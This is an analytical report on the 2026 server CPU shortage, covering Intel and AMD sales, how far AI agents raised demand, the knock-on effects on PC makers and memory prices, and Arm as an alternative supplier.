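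Predictions of when the shortage would end became less definite as the year went on. In March, Zinsner thought the shortfall would probably ease gradually but last until the end of 2026. By July, Tan expected industry-wide shortages to continue "for the foreseeable future". In October he spoke of "ongoing challenges" in future quarters and gave no end date. Su had said in March that AMD's suppliers were expanding capacity through 2026 and 2027, but that schedule did not show when supply would meet demand.

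Judging by the production schedules, large improvements are unlikely before 2027. Intel expects the Israeli accident to affect revenue until the end of March, and much of the equipment it bought in 2026 should begin to help during 2027. Its next node, Intel 14A, won't reach high volume until 2028, and Intel would have to design new processors for it. Intel also expects server CPU demand to keep growing into 2028, so even a large increase in output in 2027 may not be enough to end the waits.

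## How much of the shortage did AI agents cause?

AI agents very probably made the shortage worse, but Intel and AMD don't break down their sales by type of work, so any estimate of how much worse is a guess.

The claim to test is that agents raised demand for server CPUs beyond what Intel and AMD had planned for. Showing that AI in general raised demand would not be enough, because all the extra CPUs could have gone into GPU servers for training models. Showing that supply fell short would not be enough either, because that can happen even when demand isn't growing.

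### Intel's and AMD's sales

Both companies' data centre sales grew very quickly in 2026. Intel's April results showed data centre revenue 22% higher than a year earlier (Intel, 2026), and its July release showed growth of 59% in the second quarter (Intel, 2026). Growth reached 78% in the third quarter, the fastest in 15 years, according to *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record But Falls Short* (Martin, 2026).

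AMD's data centre revenue grew even faster. It was $5.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025. AMD (2026) reported $6.7 billion for the second quarter of 2026, and Kovar gives $8.5 billion for the third.

| Company | Quarter | Data centre revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Q1 2026 | $5.1 billion | +22% |
| Intel | Q2 2026 | $6.3 billion | +59% |
| Intel | Q3 2026 | $7.3 billion | +78% |
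| AMD | Q4 2025 | $5.4 billion | +39% |
| AMD | Q2 2026 | $6.7 billion | +107% |
| AMD | Q3 2026 | $8.5 billion | +97% |

These totals include more than CPUs. Intel's data centre group also sells networking chips, AI accelerators and custom chips for other companies. Together these brought in $951 million in the second quarter, or 15% of the group's revenue. Custom chip revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, so Xeon sales may not have grown by exactly 78%.

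AMD's total includes its Instinct GPUs, which matter much more. In the last quarter of 2025, sales of one GPU model to China brought in about $390 million, or 7% of AMD's data centre revenue. The 107% growth in the second quarter of 2026 is also measured from a low base, because US export controls had reduced sales of that GPU a year earlier.

Su said that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses each more than doubled in the third quarter, which is therefore better evidence about CPUs. That growth also beat AMD's forecast, so AMD was still planning for too little growth in the summer, months after Su had acknowledged the shortage.

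AMD's server CPU sales in the first quarter would be roughly $3.5 billion, if Mercury and Intel count the same products. Intel's server chips brought in $4.1 billion that quarter, and Mercury put Intel's share of x86 server CPU revenue at 53.8%, which leaves 46.2% for AMD.

Sales figures understate demand during a shortage because they count only the chips a company could deliver, not the orders it couldn't fill.

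### Price, product mix and volume

Revenue can rise because a company sells more chips, charges more for each model, or shifts its product mix toward more expensive models.

As an illustration, suppose Intel's prices for each model were 15% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Then

growth in volume and mix = 1.78 ÷ 1.15 − 1 = 55%

This could mean 55% more chips, or the same number of much more expensive ones. Intel's quarterly filings show that it sold 5% fewer server chips in the first quarter than a year earlier, at an average price 27% higher. In the second quarter, it sold 9% more chips than a year earlier, at an average price 48% higher.

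| Period | Server revenue | Average price | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | +20% | +27% | −5% |
| Q2 2026 | +61% | +48% | +9% |
| First half of 2026 | +40% | +38% | +2% |

(The revenue percentages exclude the group's other products.)

Almost all of Intel's server revenue growth in the first half therefore came from higher average prices. Mercury estimates that Intel's first-quarter server shipments were roughly flat, which is close to Intel's own figure.

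Intel said its average price rose in the second quarter mostly because it sold a larger share of expensive models, and to a lesser extent because it raised prices. If it charged 15% more for each model, the shift to expensive models would have raised revenue by another 29%, and selling more chips would have raised it by 9%. These increases compound to the 61% growth in revenue.

The shift toward more expensive processors could be a sign of demand from agents. A cloud company that runs thousands of sandboxes may well prefer processors with many cores, in which case chip counts understate the growth in computing capacity. But Intel also decides which models to make, and a company short of wafers has a strong incentive to make the most profitable ones.

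The number of chips in the third quarter has to be estimated. The table counts all of the data centre group's revenue as server chip revenue, which is only approximately right.

| Assumed rise in average price, including mix | Implied rise in number of chips |
|---|---|
| 15% | 55% |
| 30% | 37% |
| 48%, as in the second quarter | 20% |
| 60% | 11% |

A rise of about 20% seems the most reasonable estimate, and it fits Mercury's market shares. AMD's server revenue at least doubled, so if its average price rose by 25%, it sold about 60% more chips. Growth of 20% at Intel and 60% at AMD would raise AMD's unit share from Mercury's figure of 28.8% at the end of 2025 to 35%, close to the 35.5% Mercury reported for the third quarter.

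On those assumptions, the two companies together shipped about 31% more server CPUs than a year earlier. The match with Mercury supports only the ratio between the two companies' growth rates, so their combined growth could be higher or lower than 31%.

### How much of the gap came from supply

In both filings, Intel blamed "internal supply constraints" for its shortage of server chips. It delivered fewer server chips in the first quarter than a year earlier, so it would have been short even if demand had not grown.

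Morningstar estimates that Intel lost at least $1 billion of sales that quarter. If the lost sales were exactly $1 billion, all for server chips at the average price, Intel would have sold roughly 24% more server chips without the shortage.

| | Server chips (first quarter of 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Delivered in the first quarter of 2026 | 95 |
| Missing | 23 |
| Demand | 118 |

Of the 23 missing chips, 5 correspond to the fall in deliveries and 18 to growth in demand. On this estimate, lower output caused about a fifth of Intel's first-quarter gap. Some of the lost sales were probably PC chips, which would make the fall in server deliveries a larger part of the server gap.

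By the second quarter, Intel was delivering more server chips than a year earlier but couldn't meet demand. Rising demand had become the main cause of the shortage, although Intel's factories still couldn't increase output quickly enough.

### Other reasons customers wanted more CPUs

The most obvious alternative explanation for the shortage is the boom in GPU servers, each of which needs host CPUs. Intel and AMD have both won large orders for these CPUs. Nvidia chose Intel's Xeon 6 for its DGX Rubin NVL8 systems, and AMD's Lisa Su said several of the largest AI developers and cloud companies had chosen EPYC.

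However, host CPUs are probably a small share of the server CPUs sold. IDC put spending on GPU servers at $87.4 billion in the second quarter. Prices vary widely, but if a typical GPU server has eight GPUs and two CPUs and costs $400,000, that spending bought about 218,000 servers with 437,000 host CPUs. Jon Peddie Research counted 8.13 million server CPUs shipped the following quarter, so host CPUs would be about 5% of the total. If the average server cost only $200,000, they would be about 11%.

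AMD's plans suggest something similar. An analyst asked Su about roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD data centre deployments expected in 2027. At 246 kilowatts per Helios rack, that would be about 12,200 racks with about 220,000 host CPUs. This is less than 1% of a year's server CPU shipments at the third-quarter rate.

Host CPUs matter more when measured by revenue, because GPU servers tend to use expensive models. Demand for host CPUs can also cause a severe shortage of those models while other chips are easier to get. That may be why Lenovo's executives blamed GPU servers for their long waits.

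Ordinary chatbots add less to this than it might seem, because most of their CPU work runs on those same host CPUs. Counting all inference as a separate cause would therefore count many of the same chips twice, although a growing chatbot service also needs more web servers and databases.

Replacement of old servers is harder to rule out. In January, Zinsner named it as a source of demand alongside AI, and sales figures are consistent with that. AMD's sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled, whereas sales to cloud companies should have grown much faster if agents in the cloud were the only cause. Banks, retailers and hospitals buy servers for many purposes, and some were probably overdue for new ones.

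Some businesses may also have switched from Intel to AMD. Su said AMD had gained dozens of first-time business customers in the third quarter. A customer who buys an EPYC because no Xeon is available adds to AMD's sales but not to total demand, so AMD's sales growth would overstate the market's growth.

PC upgrades can explain part of the shortage in early 2026, but not why it lasted. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, which gave many owners of older PCs a reason to replace them. Strong PC demand can reduce the supply of older Xeons, which share Intel 7 lines with PC chips. Intel said demand for PC chips also exceeded supply in the first half of 2026, when it sold 10% fewer of them than a year earlier. By the third quarter, PC chip revenue was falling because high memory prices were discouraging buyers, but Xeons were still in short supply.

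### Early and duplicate orders

The Chinese customers who bought CPUs early to avoid rising memory prices could have caused a noticeable but temporary increase in demand. For example, if China accounts for 20% of server CPU demand and customers there order half a quarter's supply early, total demand rises by 10% in that quarter and falls by the same amount later.

Intel's data centre revenue rose in every quarter, which suggests that early buying was not the main cause of the shortage. If it had been, sales should have weakened by the middle of the year. A backlog of unfilled orders could hide a small fall in new ones, but probably not for nine months while deliveries were increasing.

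Duplicate orders can make a shortage look much worse than it is. A buyer who expects to receive only half of an order has a reason to order twice as much, or to place the same order with several suppliers and cancel the ones that arrive last. Suppose ten buyers need 1,000 CPUs each and a supplier has 7,000. If each orders what it needs, the supplier is 3,000 short. If each orders 2,000, the supplier appears to be 13,000 short, but the real shortage is still 3,000.

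An executive told Martin that hyperscalers ask for everything a supplier has, and then for more. Customers are likely to over-order in these conditions, which would inflate the companies' order books and demand forecasts. It would affect sales less, since customers pay for the chips they receive, but some of those chips could end up in storage.

The clearest sign of duplicate orders would be a wave of cancellations once waiting times shortened. Earlier signs would be rising CPU inventories at server makers and cloud companies, or CPU shipments growing faster than the number of servers going into use.

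Some evidence points against large-scale duplication. Su said sales of EPYC servers to final business customers reached a record in the third quarter, so server makers weren't simply storing the chips. She also said customers were going ahead with the other infrastructure their data centres needed. Intel's stock of finished goods was $2.76 billion at the end of June, slightly less than in December, although sales had grown. That figure covers all of Intel's products and excludes stock held by its customers.

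Customers have also made longer commitments. In *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner*, for the April earnings call, Tan and Zinsner (2026) announced several long-term agreements, including one with Google. They reported more in July. A customer who has to take delivery of every chip it orders is less likely to order too many, but Tan and Zinsner did not say whether the agreements include that obligation.

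### The evidence that agents increased demand

Su made the most direct statement in November, when she said that cloud companies had added "significant EPYC capacity in the quarter for personal and enterprise agents". This is stronger evidence than her remarks in March, because she was describing chips that customers had already installed, and she said what they were for. But she didn't say how many chips they had added, and cloud companies can rent the same servers to customers who don't run agents.

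Intel's statements about agents became more specific during the year, then less specific. In April, Zinsner said that investment in CPUs was accelerating as AI moved from training to inference and then to agents. In October, the company said agents were "driving increased customer interest" in its products, but it gave no figures for that interest or any resulting orders.

The companies also use "AI" broadly. In July, Zinsner said that Intel's "AI-driven businesses" contributed about 70% of revenue, or roughly $11.3 billion. The data centre group took in $6.3 billion, so at least $5 billion came from other businesses. Much of that was probably from AI PCs, which have circuits for running small AI models and made up two thirds of Intel's PC chip revenue. The 70% figure therefore doesn't indicate how much computing power agents use.

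Purchases of CPU-only servers would be better evidence, because their processors can't be host CPUs. AMD has designed Helion for this market, and Su said every major server maker planned to offer it. But the first systems were due to ship only in the fourth quarter of 2026, too late to have contributed to the shortage in March. Before then, companies could run agents on ordinary CPU servers, but sales figures for those servers don't show what buyers use them for.

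*SwarmX* describes a cluster with several million CPU cores, which is useful evidence because it doesn't come from a company's sales presentation. If the cluster has three million cores, with 128 per chip, it contains about 23,000 CPUs. About 35 such clusters would use a tenth of the server CPUs shipped in the third quarter. A few dozen large agent services could therefore noticeably affect the market, although this cluster is used for video generation as well as agents.

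Intel and AMD both have an interest in the agent explanation, because a shortage caused by a lasting change in computing suggests years of growth, whereas one caused by old servers and a slow factory suggests that sales will eventually fall back. The explanation may still be right. The two companies know more about their customers' plans than anyone else, and they have backed their forecasts with large orders for equipment and components, although they would have done the same if they had forecast general AI growth.

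### How many agents would it take?

Measurements of agents' CPU use make it possible to check the explanation from the other direction. Suppose agents used a tenth of one quarter's server CPUs, about 800,000 chips, with an average of 64 cores each and 40% utilisation. The number of tasks they would have to run is

tasks per day = chips × cores per chip × 86,400 × utilisation ÷ core-seconds per task

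| Type of task | Core-seconds per task | Tasks per day |
|---|---|---|
| Light coding task | 50 | 35 billion |
| KLEE installation | Up to 864 | At least 2 billion |
| Long run with heavy builds (invented) | 10,000 | 180 million |

Thirty-five billion tasks a day is more than four for every person on Earth, so light coding tasks can't plausibly account for even this share of shipments. The last row is much more plausible, because 10,000 core-seconds is four cores busy for about 42 minutes, which a long session of building and testing software could well need.

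Operators may also buy far more capacity than their agents use on average. If they reserved 1.5 logical cores for every agent, as in the *Beyond Energy* tests, the same chips would support only about 68 million agents at once. Cloud companies that expect rapid growth will install servers before they need them. The calculation also leaves out the databases and websites that agents use, which may run on other companies' servers.

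AI agents can therefore explain the shortage only if many of them run much heavier tasks than those in most published tests, or if operators reserve or buy more capacity than the agents use. Both are plausible, but neither is established for the industry as a whole.

### What the timing suggests

Agents probably did not start the shortage. Intel was already short of chips in October 2025, a few months before the surge in business use of agents that AMD's finance chief described. That shortage had used up Intel's reserve stock before the waits that Nikkei reported in March, and companies adopting agents that winter were competing for an unusually small supply.

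The case that agents contributed to the shortage is stronger later in the year. In April, Zinsner expected industry-wide server CPU unit sales to grow by a double-digit percentage in 2026. By July he expected "strong double-digit" growth in both 2026 and 2027. AMD also sold more than it had forecast in the third quarter. Early buying in China should have faded by then, and PC demand had weakened. Companies replacing old servers could still have contributed, but they usually plan replacements well ahead, so this is a less convincing explanation for why demand repeatedly exceeded forecasts.

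Something new was clearly adding to demand, and AI agents are the most likely source of a large part of it. This supports the claim that agents pushed 2026 demand beyond what Intel and AMD had planned for, but not the stronger claim that they caused most of the shortage. Comparing the core-hours sold for agent sandboxes with those sold for everything else would show how large the agents' share was, and the cloud companies have those records.

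## What did the shortage do to PC and server buyers?

Intel and AMD prioritized server chips, so PC makers ran short of processors in the first half of 2026, and cheap ones became especially hard to get. Rising memory prices then cut demand for PCs. By October PC makers were ordering fewer processors, while cloud companies still couldn't get enough.

### Why a chipmaker short of wafers favours servers

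A server processor sells for far more than a PC processor but also uses much more silicon, so the useful comparison is revenue per wafer. In this example, each wafer has 600 square centimetres of usable area and an average of 0.1 defects per square centimetre. The die sizes and prices are invented.

| | Cheap PC chip | Expensive PC chip | Server chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies in each processor | 1 | 1 | 4 |
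| Area of each die | 1.5 cm² | 2.5 cm² | 4 cm² |
| Dies per wafer | 400 | 240 | 150 |
| Yield | 86% | 78% | 67% |
| Processors per wafer | 344 | 187 | 25 |
| Price | $100 | $350 | $3,000 |
| Revenue per wafer | $34,400 | $65,450 | $75,000 |

The server chip earns more than twice as much per wafer as the cheap PC chip, but only about 15% more than the expensive one. If it sold for less than $1,376, it would earn less than either PC chip. A company with these choices would cut its cheap PC chips first and keep making expensive ones. That fits what Jose Liao of Asus told Nikkei in March, that Intel was favouring high-end chips.

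Server chips also cost more to package and test, so comparing revenue overstates their advantage over PC chips. In the first quarter, Intel's data centre group had an operating margin of 31%, slightly below its PC group's 33%. In the second quarter, the data centre group's margin rose to 40% and the PC group's fell to 26%. One-off items distort both comparisons, because sales of written-down stock raised the PC group's profit in the first quarter and inventory charges lowered it in the second.

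Profit margins are therefore unlikely to be the only reason Intel began moving wafers to servers in 2025. It was also losing server customers to AMD, and a cloud company that fills a data centre with EPYC chips may not buy Xeons for that building for years.

Giving up a PC chip only helps server buyers if the same wafer or die can go into a server chip.

| PC chip given up | Server chip wanted | Can one replace the other? |
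|---|---|---|
| Raptor Lake (Intel 7) | Fourth- or fifth-generation Xeon | Yes, by starting different wafers on the same lines |
| Eight-core desktop Ryzen | EPYC Turin with up to 128 cores | Yes, both use the same core die |
| Panther Lake (Intel 18A) | Xeon 6 (Intel 3) | Only after Intel converts the production line |
| Core Ultra 200S (core dies from TSMC) | Any Xeon | No, because it frees no Intel wafers for the cores |

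AMD has the most flexibility in choosing between desktop and server chips, because they can use the same dies. A 128-core Turin server chip contains 16 eight-core dies, each of which could have gone into a desktop Ryzen. If each Ryzen sells for $300, AMD earns more from the Turin at any price above $4,800, before the extra packaging costs. Laptop chips use different dies, so AMD has to choose between laptop and server chips earlier, when it orders wafers from TSMC.

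### PC makers and Intel's newest chips

In March, heise online expected entry-level and mid-range processors to become scarce because they earn the least. In May, Nikkei Asia, citing several unnamed people in the industry, reported that Intel had effectively stopped giving PC makers any more Intel 7 chips for consumer machines and was pressing them to use its 18A chips instead. Tom's Hardware's *Intel tells PC makers to adopt 18A CPUs or lose their supply* summarises that report.

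One PC maker ordered 100 Intel 7 processors and received 20, plus ten 18A chips it had not asked for. An executive at the company said Intel would give the 18A chips to other PC makers if it refused them. Another executive said Intel was sending Intel 7 chips to industrial customers as well as server customers, because margins on industrial chips were about 20% higher than on consumer ones.

To switch from one chip to the other, a PC maker has to design and test a new machine, which one executive said would take at least three months. A laptop redesigned in May would therefore have reached shops in August at the earliest. Some of the 18A chips were also expensive, and PC makers felt they had to add better screens and other parts to justify the price. One source said that PC makers had designed their first few 18A models "mainly as a favor to Intel".

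Intel told Nikkei that its Core Series 3 chips were "integral" to its PC strategy, but did not confirm that it was steering customers towards them. Its own figures are consistent with the report that it was. In January, Intel said PC makers had over 200 laptop designs using Core Ultra Series 3. By July, it counted more than 400 designs, though that total may include other kinds of machine. PC makers could have chosen some of these designs without being steered, because the chips had good reviews and older chips were scarce.

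The effect on cheap laptops may have been smaller than Nikkei's story suggests. Intel describes Core Series 3 (Wildcat Lake), its cheaper 18A family, as a mainstream chip. But it had been on sale for only about a month when the story appeared, so PC makers were being asked to commit to it before they knew how well it would sell.

Laptop makers' supply improved sooner than they had feared. In March, an executive at a gaming PC company told Nikkei that PC makers would receive far fewer processors in the second quarter. But total CPU shipments, which normally fall slightly in the second quarter, rose more than 10% from the first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop CPU shipments crater 20% amid high component costs*. Mercury Research attributed the rise to a large increase in Intel's supply, especially of laptop chips. Desktop shipments fell, so the executive may still have been right about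 gaming PCs.

### Retail prices and list prices

Chipmakers publish list prices, but large PC makers negotiate their own prices, and shops can charge more or less than the list price. A rise in one of these prices doesn't always lead to an equal rise in the others.

The retail price of the Ryzen 5 5600 in Germany had risen by about 40% from its low, to roughly €112 including tax. That was still far below the $199 list price at which AMD launched the chip in 2022. Shops had withdrawn a deep discount on an old chip, which hurts anyone building a cheap PC but doesn't mean that processors in general cost 40% more.

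PC makers faced increases in their negotiated prices, and these increases probably continued after March. In April, Intel expected its second-quarter results to benefit from "a full quarter of pricing actions". WinFuture's *Intel kommt nicht nach* (2026) reported that in September Tan hinted at further increases, and that CPU demand was 50% higher than Intel's capacity. At that level of demand, Intel could have filled only two orders in three, although duplicate orders may have inflated the demand figure.

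### What the shortage added to the price of a PC

Suppose an $800 PC contains a $150 processor. A 15% increase, the top of the range Nikkei reported in March, adds

$150 × 0.15 = $22.50

or 2.8% of the price of the machine. If the PC maker and the shop both raise their prices in proportion to their costs, the customer may pay a few dollars more than that.

Memory added much more to the cost of a PC. In *Intel says PC market is 'a tale of two kingdoms'*, published on 15 August, Roach (2026) put the extra cost of memory at $300 or $400 for a $5,000 PC. Roach doesn't specify how much memory the PC has or when the increase began, so the figure is only a rough guide. Some of the rise came before March.

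An $800 PC has less memory than the expensive one. If it has a quarter to half as much, the extra cost is $75 to $200.

| Change | Added cost | Share of an $800 PC |
|---|---|---|
| Processor price rises 15% | $22.50 | 2.8% |
| PC maker has to use a processor costing $50 more (invented) | $50 | 6.3% |
| Memory costs more | $75–200 | 9–25% |

On these figures, memory added three to nine times as much cost as the higher processor price did. The middle row shows that being unable to buy a cheap processor can matter more than the price increase. A PC maker that buys a more expensive chip because the old one has run out pays the full difference in price, and may also spend more on the screen.

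The memory shortage also came from the AI boom. Data centres need huge amounts of DRAM (working memory) and NAND (flash storage). According to TechSpot, this demand diverted factory capacity that had previously served PCs and other consumer electronics. The memory maker Micron closed its almost 30-year-old consumer memory business. Some PC owners put off upgrades because a new processor would also require DDR5, a newer and very expensive type of memory.

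Sales of cheap PCs were hit hardest. Robert Hallock, an Intel vice-president, told Roach that low-end and mainstream PCs were "really taking a beating", while sales of expensive machines might even be growing. An extra $100 adds 12.5% to the price of an $800 PC but only 2% to that of a $5,000 one. PC makers short of memory and processors also had a reason to put them into their most profitable models. S.Y. Hsu, co-chief executive of Asus, said the company was doing this, according to Tom's Hardware.

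### Which server buyers got chips

The largest server buyers could protect themselves with long-term agreements, in which a customer typically promises to buy a set amount in return for a more secure supply. Google signed one with Intel in the first quarter, and Intel announced more in July. But a customer that promises to buy 100,000 processors a year at $2,000 each and later needs only 70,000 may have to pay $60 million for chips it can't use.

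On 23 July, *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the shortage was also pushing Chinese cloud and internet companies into long-term supply commitments with Intel and AMD. Such commitments had previously been common only for the scarcest components. Reuters had named Alibaba and Tencent among the two chipmakers' Chinese customers in February (RTÉ), but this doesn't show that either company made such a commitment.

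These customers had good reason to commit. Some buyers in China had been waiting up to six months for older Xeons, and a cloud company without processors can't build the servers it planned to rent out. The deals also suited Intel and AMD, which were about to spend heavily on capacity or components and wanted assurance that customers would still buy the chips when they were ready.

Long-term agreements can make a shortage worse for buyers without them. Suppose a supplier expects to make 100,000 processors in a quarter and has promised 70,000 of them to customers with agreements. If it makes only 90,000 and keeps its promises, the number left for other buyers falls from 30,000 to 20,000, so a 10% fall in output cuts their supply by 33%.

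Small buyers don't necessarily do badly, however. The executive who told Martin in October that he had seen no such shortage works for an American systems integrator that serves ordinary businesses. He suspected that brands such as Dell had suitable allocations. A small company benefits from Dell's position in the queue if it buys a finished Dell server rather than loose processors from a distributor.

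His customers also wanted different machines. He said they were not yet building data centres for the autonomous agents that need about one CPU per GPU. A hospital that orders 20 standard servers on a predictable schedule is much easier to supply than a cloud company that wants every high-core-count chip available. But he expected his customers to run more AI models on their own premises, which would require "way more CPUs". If he is right, the shortage may affect them later.

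His account is one anonymous executive's view of one group of American customers, so it can't show that most businesses were getting enough chips. But it fits AMD's report of record EPYC sales to final business customers in the same quarter. Jon Peddie Research also found that server CPU shipments grew 23%, from 6.59 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.13 million a year later. The earlier estimate of 31% was based on revenue and market shares, and depended on assumptions about prices. Most buyers were therefore competing for a growing supply, and some got all they wanted while others waited.

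### How PC demand fell

PC sales weakened gradually at first. Mujtaba (2026) reported in *The Global PC Market Declined By 4.9% Versus Last Year* that second-quarter shipments were 4.9% lower than a year earlier. Desktop processor shipments had already fallen by more than 20%, according to Mercury Research figures that Silva reported in August in *Analysts note 20% drop in desktop CPU shipments during Q2 2026*.

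PC shipments then fell sharply. The research firm Gartner estimated third-quarter shipments at 55.4 million, down 22.4% from a year earlier. Counterpoint, another research firm, estimated 57 million, down 21%. Both estimates appear in EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026).

| Period | What the figure measures | Change from a year earlier | Source of the estimate |
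|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2026 | PCs shipped | −4.9% | Mujtaba |
| Q2 2026 | Desktop CPUs shipped | More than −20% | Mercury |
| Q3 2026 | PC CPUs shipped | −6.5% | Jon Peddie Research |
| Q3 2026 | PCs shipped | −21% to −22.4% | Counterpoint and Gartner |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | PCs shipped | −27% | Counterpoint |
| 2027 (planning assumption) | PCs shipped | Double-digit fall | AMD |

Intel had expected a weak second half, and in April it was already planning for full-year PC sales to fall by a low double-digit percentage. If first-quarter shipments were flat and Counterpoint's forecast for the fourth quarter is right, the average fall across the four quarters would be about 13%. Tan said on Intel's October earnings call that the decline had accelerated over the previous two months as PC makers cut their stocks of chips.

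Lisa Su similarly said on 3 November that PC sales to final customers had slowed late in the third quarter as memory and other components became more expensive, and that AMD was planning for the market to shrink by a double-digit percentage in 2027 (Kovar). Intel expected the slowdown to last at least until the middle of that year.

### How much was due to memory?

Almost everyone who explained the fall blamed memory first. Intel has a reason to blame memory, because its own failure to supply chips would be a more embarrassing explanation. But AMD, Gartner and Mercury also pointed to component costs, and Gartner and Mercury don't have Intel's motive because they don't sell processors.

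If, as in the price calculation above, a PC costs $22.50 more because of its processor and $75 to $200 more because of its memory, the processor accounts for roughly 10% to 23% of the combined increase. If buyers respond only to the final price, the processor would account for about the same share of the sales lost to these two increases. Higher storage prices would make the processor's share smaller, and having to switch to a more expensive chip would make it larger.

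Shipments are better evidence of whether PC makers lacked processors. Gartner's and Counterpoint's percentages imply that PC makers shipped 15 to 16 million fewer machines in the third quarter than a year earlier. Jon Peddie Research's figures show that Intel and AMD shipped only about 4 million fewer PC processors. If a lack of processors had caused the fall in PC shipments, processor shipments should have fallen by much more. The firms count different things, and the PC totals include Apple's machines, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 10 million.

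Desktops are a less clear case. Intel had 67.8% of desktop processor shipments in the second quarter of 2025 and 65.1% a year later, while AMD's share rose from 32.2% to 34.9%. If the total fell by exactly 20%, then

Intel's change = (0.80 × 65.1 ÷ 67.8) − 1 = −23%

AMD's change = (0.80 × 34.9 ÷ 32.2) − 1 = −13%

AMD's desktop sales fell even though the company didn't depend on Intel's factories, which suggests that most of the decline had a cause common to both companies. If Intel's shipments had fallen by 13%, as AMD's did, the total would have fallen by 13% instead of 20%. So roughly a third of the decline may have come from problems specific to Intel, such as the lack of Intel 7 chips. Silva suggests that Intel may also have lost sales because buyers liked AMD's gaming processors and the longer upgrade path its motherboards offer. AMD was short of chips too, so this comparison can't completely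 separate the effects of memory problems from those of the processor shortage.

Two other causes had little to do with either shortage. The Windows 10 upgrades of late 2025 made 2026 look worse by comparison. Jon Peddie Research found that gamers had bought parts early, in the last quarter of 2025, because they expected memory and storage prices to rise. Those gamers were no longer buying in 2026.

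The CPU shortage probably reduced PC sales in the first half of the year, when Intel said it couldn't meet demand for PC chips. By the third quarter, memory was clearly the larger problem. The CPU shortage may still have reduced sales indirectly, since Gartner listed "fewer affordable devices" among its reasons for the decline, and cheap chips being scarce was one cause of there being fewer such devices.

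### Why server CPUs stayed short

A rise in memory prices can cut PC sales heavily while server orders keep growing. A household can keep an old laptop for another year if a new one costs $150 more, but a cloud company that has already promised computing power to its customers has less choice, and the revenue from a server may cover the extra cost of its memory. Mercury's president, Dean McCarron, said in November that suppliers expected PC processor shipments to fall by more than 20% in the fourth quarter while server processors "continued to grow strongly" (Lilly).

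Unsold PC chips can't make up for the shortage of server chips. Laptop processors, for example, don't fit server sockets. Intel has to make server chips instead, and for its most popular Xeons, it has to change the production lines first.

In October, Intel decided to take some Panther Lake capacity offline to make more Granite Rapids chips, the main Xeon 6 family. Tom's Hardware's *Intel confirms Nova Lake will use advanced 18A-P node* attributes the plan to Intel's finance chief. Intel will convert the production lines, which are in Oregon, from 18A to Intel 3. 金融界's *AI需求推动，英特尔正把部分CPU产能从客户端产品转向数据中心产品* (2026) reports that the extra output should begin in the second half of 2027. Intel is also expanding Fab 24 in Ireland to make more Xeons, but expects production there to start only at the end of 2027.

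The delay creates a risk for PC buyers because, if memory prices return to normal in the second half of 2027, PC demand could recover just as Intel's Oregon lines switch to server chips. Intel has begun installing equipment early at Fab 62 in Arizona, where it plans to make 18A chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs*. Whether PC makers face another processor shortage will depend partly on how soon Fab 62 can replace the PC capacity lost in Oregon.

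## Can buyers use other CPUs, or fewer of them?

The main substitutes for Intel and AMD server processors are Arm-based chips, which the largest cloud companies were already installing in large numbers. But the newest Arm chips were also scarce in 2026, and not all software runs on Arm. Operators can also get more work out of the CPUs they have, because agents leave them idle much of the time.

### Moving a sandbox from x86 to Arm

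A program compiled for an x86 processor is a list of x86 instructions, which an Arm processor can't carry out. A compiler can turn the same source code into either kind of instruction, so developers rarely have to rewrite the program, but they have to recompile it along with every compiled library it uses. A Python script can run unchanged on an Arm version of Python, but it will fail if it needs a library that nobody has compiled for Arm.

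An agent's sandbox usually starts from a container image, a packaged copy of the tools and libraries it needs. The operator has to build a second image for Arm, and can publish both under one name so that each server downloads the right one. This is fairly easy for a service with a few standard images. Customers who supply their own images have to build Arm versions too.

Testing takes longer because Arm chips give programs fewer guarantees than x86 chips about the order in which one core sees another's changes to memory, so a hidden timing bug may appear only after the move. If a customer's product runs on x86 servers, a coding agent that tests it on Arm may miss faults that occur only on x86. The customer may also depend on a commercial program with no Arm version. An emulator can run x86 programs on Arm, but it usually needs several times as much processor time, so it is a poor solution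 to a CPU shortage.

Common agent tools run on Arm. Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), the Georgia Tech and Intel team that measured agents' tool time, ran all five of their workloads on Nvidia's Grace, an Arm processor, as well as on a Xeon (*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*). These were standard research programs, though, and a bank's 15-year-old software could be much harder to move to Arm.

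### Arm's own data centre CPU

Arm has traditionally licensed its designs to other companies and collected royalties on the chips they make. In March 2026 it launched its own finished data centre processor, the Arm AGI CPU. Meta, the lead customer, helped develop it. Arm said in May that OpenAI and three AI chipmakers, Cerebras, Positron and Rebellions, were also integrating it into their systems.

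Arm soon had more demand than it could supply. The table combines Arm's statements with 金融界's *“CPU文艺复兴”正在上演* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas. The amounts cover two fiscal years, from April 2026 to March 2028.

| 2026 | Customer demand | Supply or revenue forecast |
|---|---|---|
| March | $1 billion | Supply arranged for $1 billion |
| May | Over $2 billion | Forecast still $1 billion, because extra supply was not yet arranged |
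| July | Over $2 billion | Manufacturing capacity secured for $1 billion |
| September | $2 billion or more | Haas much more confident of supplying it |
| November | Orders extending into 2027 | Up to $2 billion, with capacity still expanding |

For much of the year, then, Arm had secured capacity for at most half of the orders customers wanted to place. A buyer who turned to Arm because Intel was short of chips would have had to wait there too.

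Deliveries of Arm's AGI CPU also came too late to help in 2026. In July, Arm said it had delivered "initial product" to multiple customers, and Wang (2026), in *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028*, expected shipments by the end of the year. In October, Arm (2026) was still presenting rack designs, partner systems and software readiness at an industry summit. By November, it expected its first commercial deliveries between January and March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026), so the July deliveries were probably early units for testing.

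Even $2 billion of sales by Arm would add little to the supply of server CPUs. At $5,000 per chip, a price assumed only for illustration, that would be 400,000 chips over about five quarters. At the third-quarter rate of 8.13 million, other suppliers would ship about 41 million server CPUs in that time, so Arm would add roughly 1%. Its chips could still matter a great deal to a few customers, since Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that want the most CPUs.

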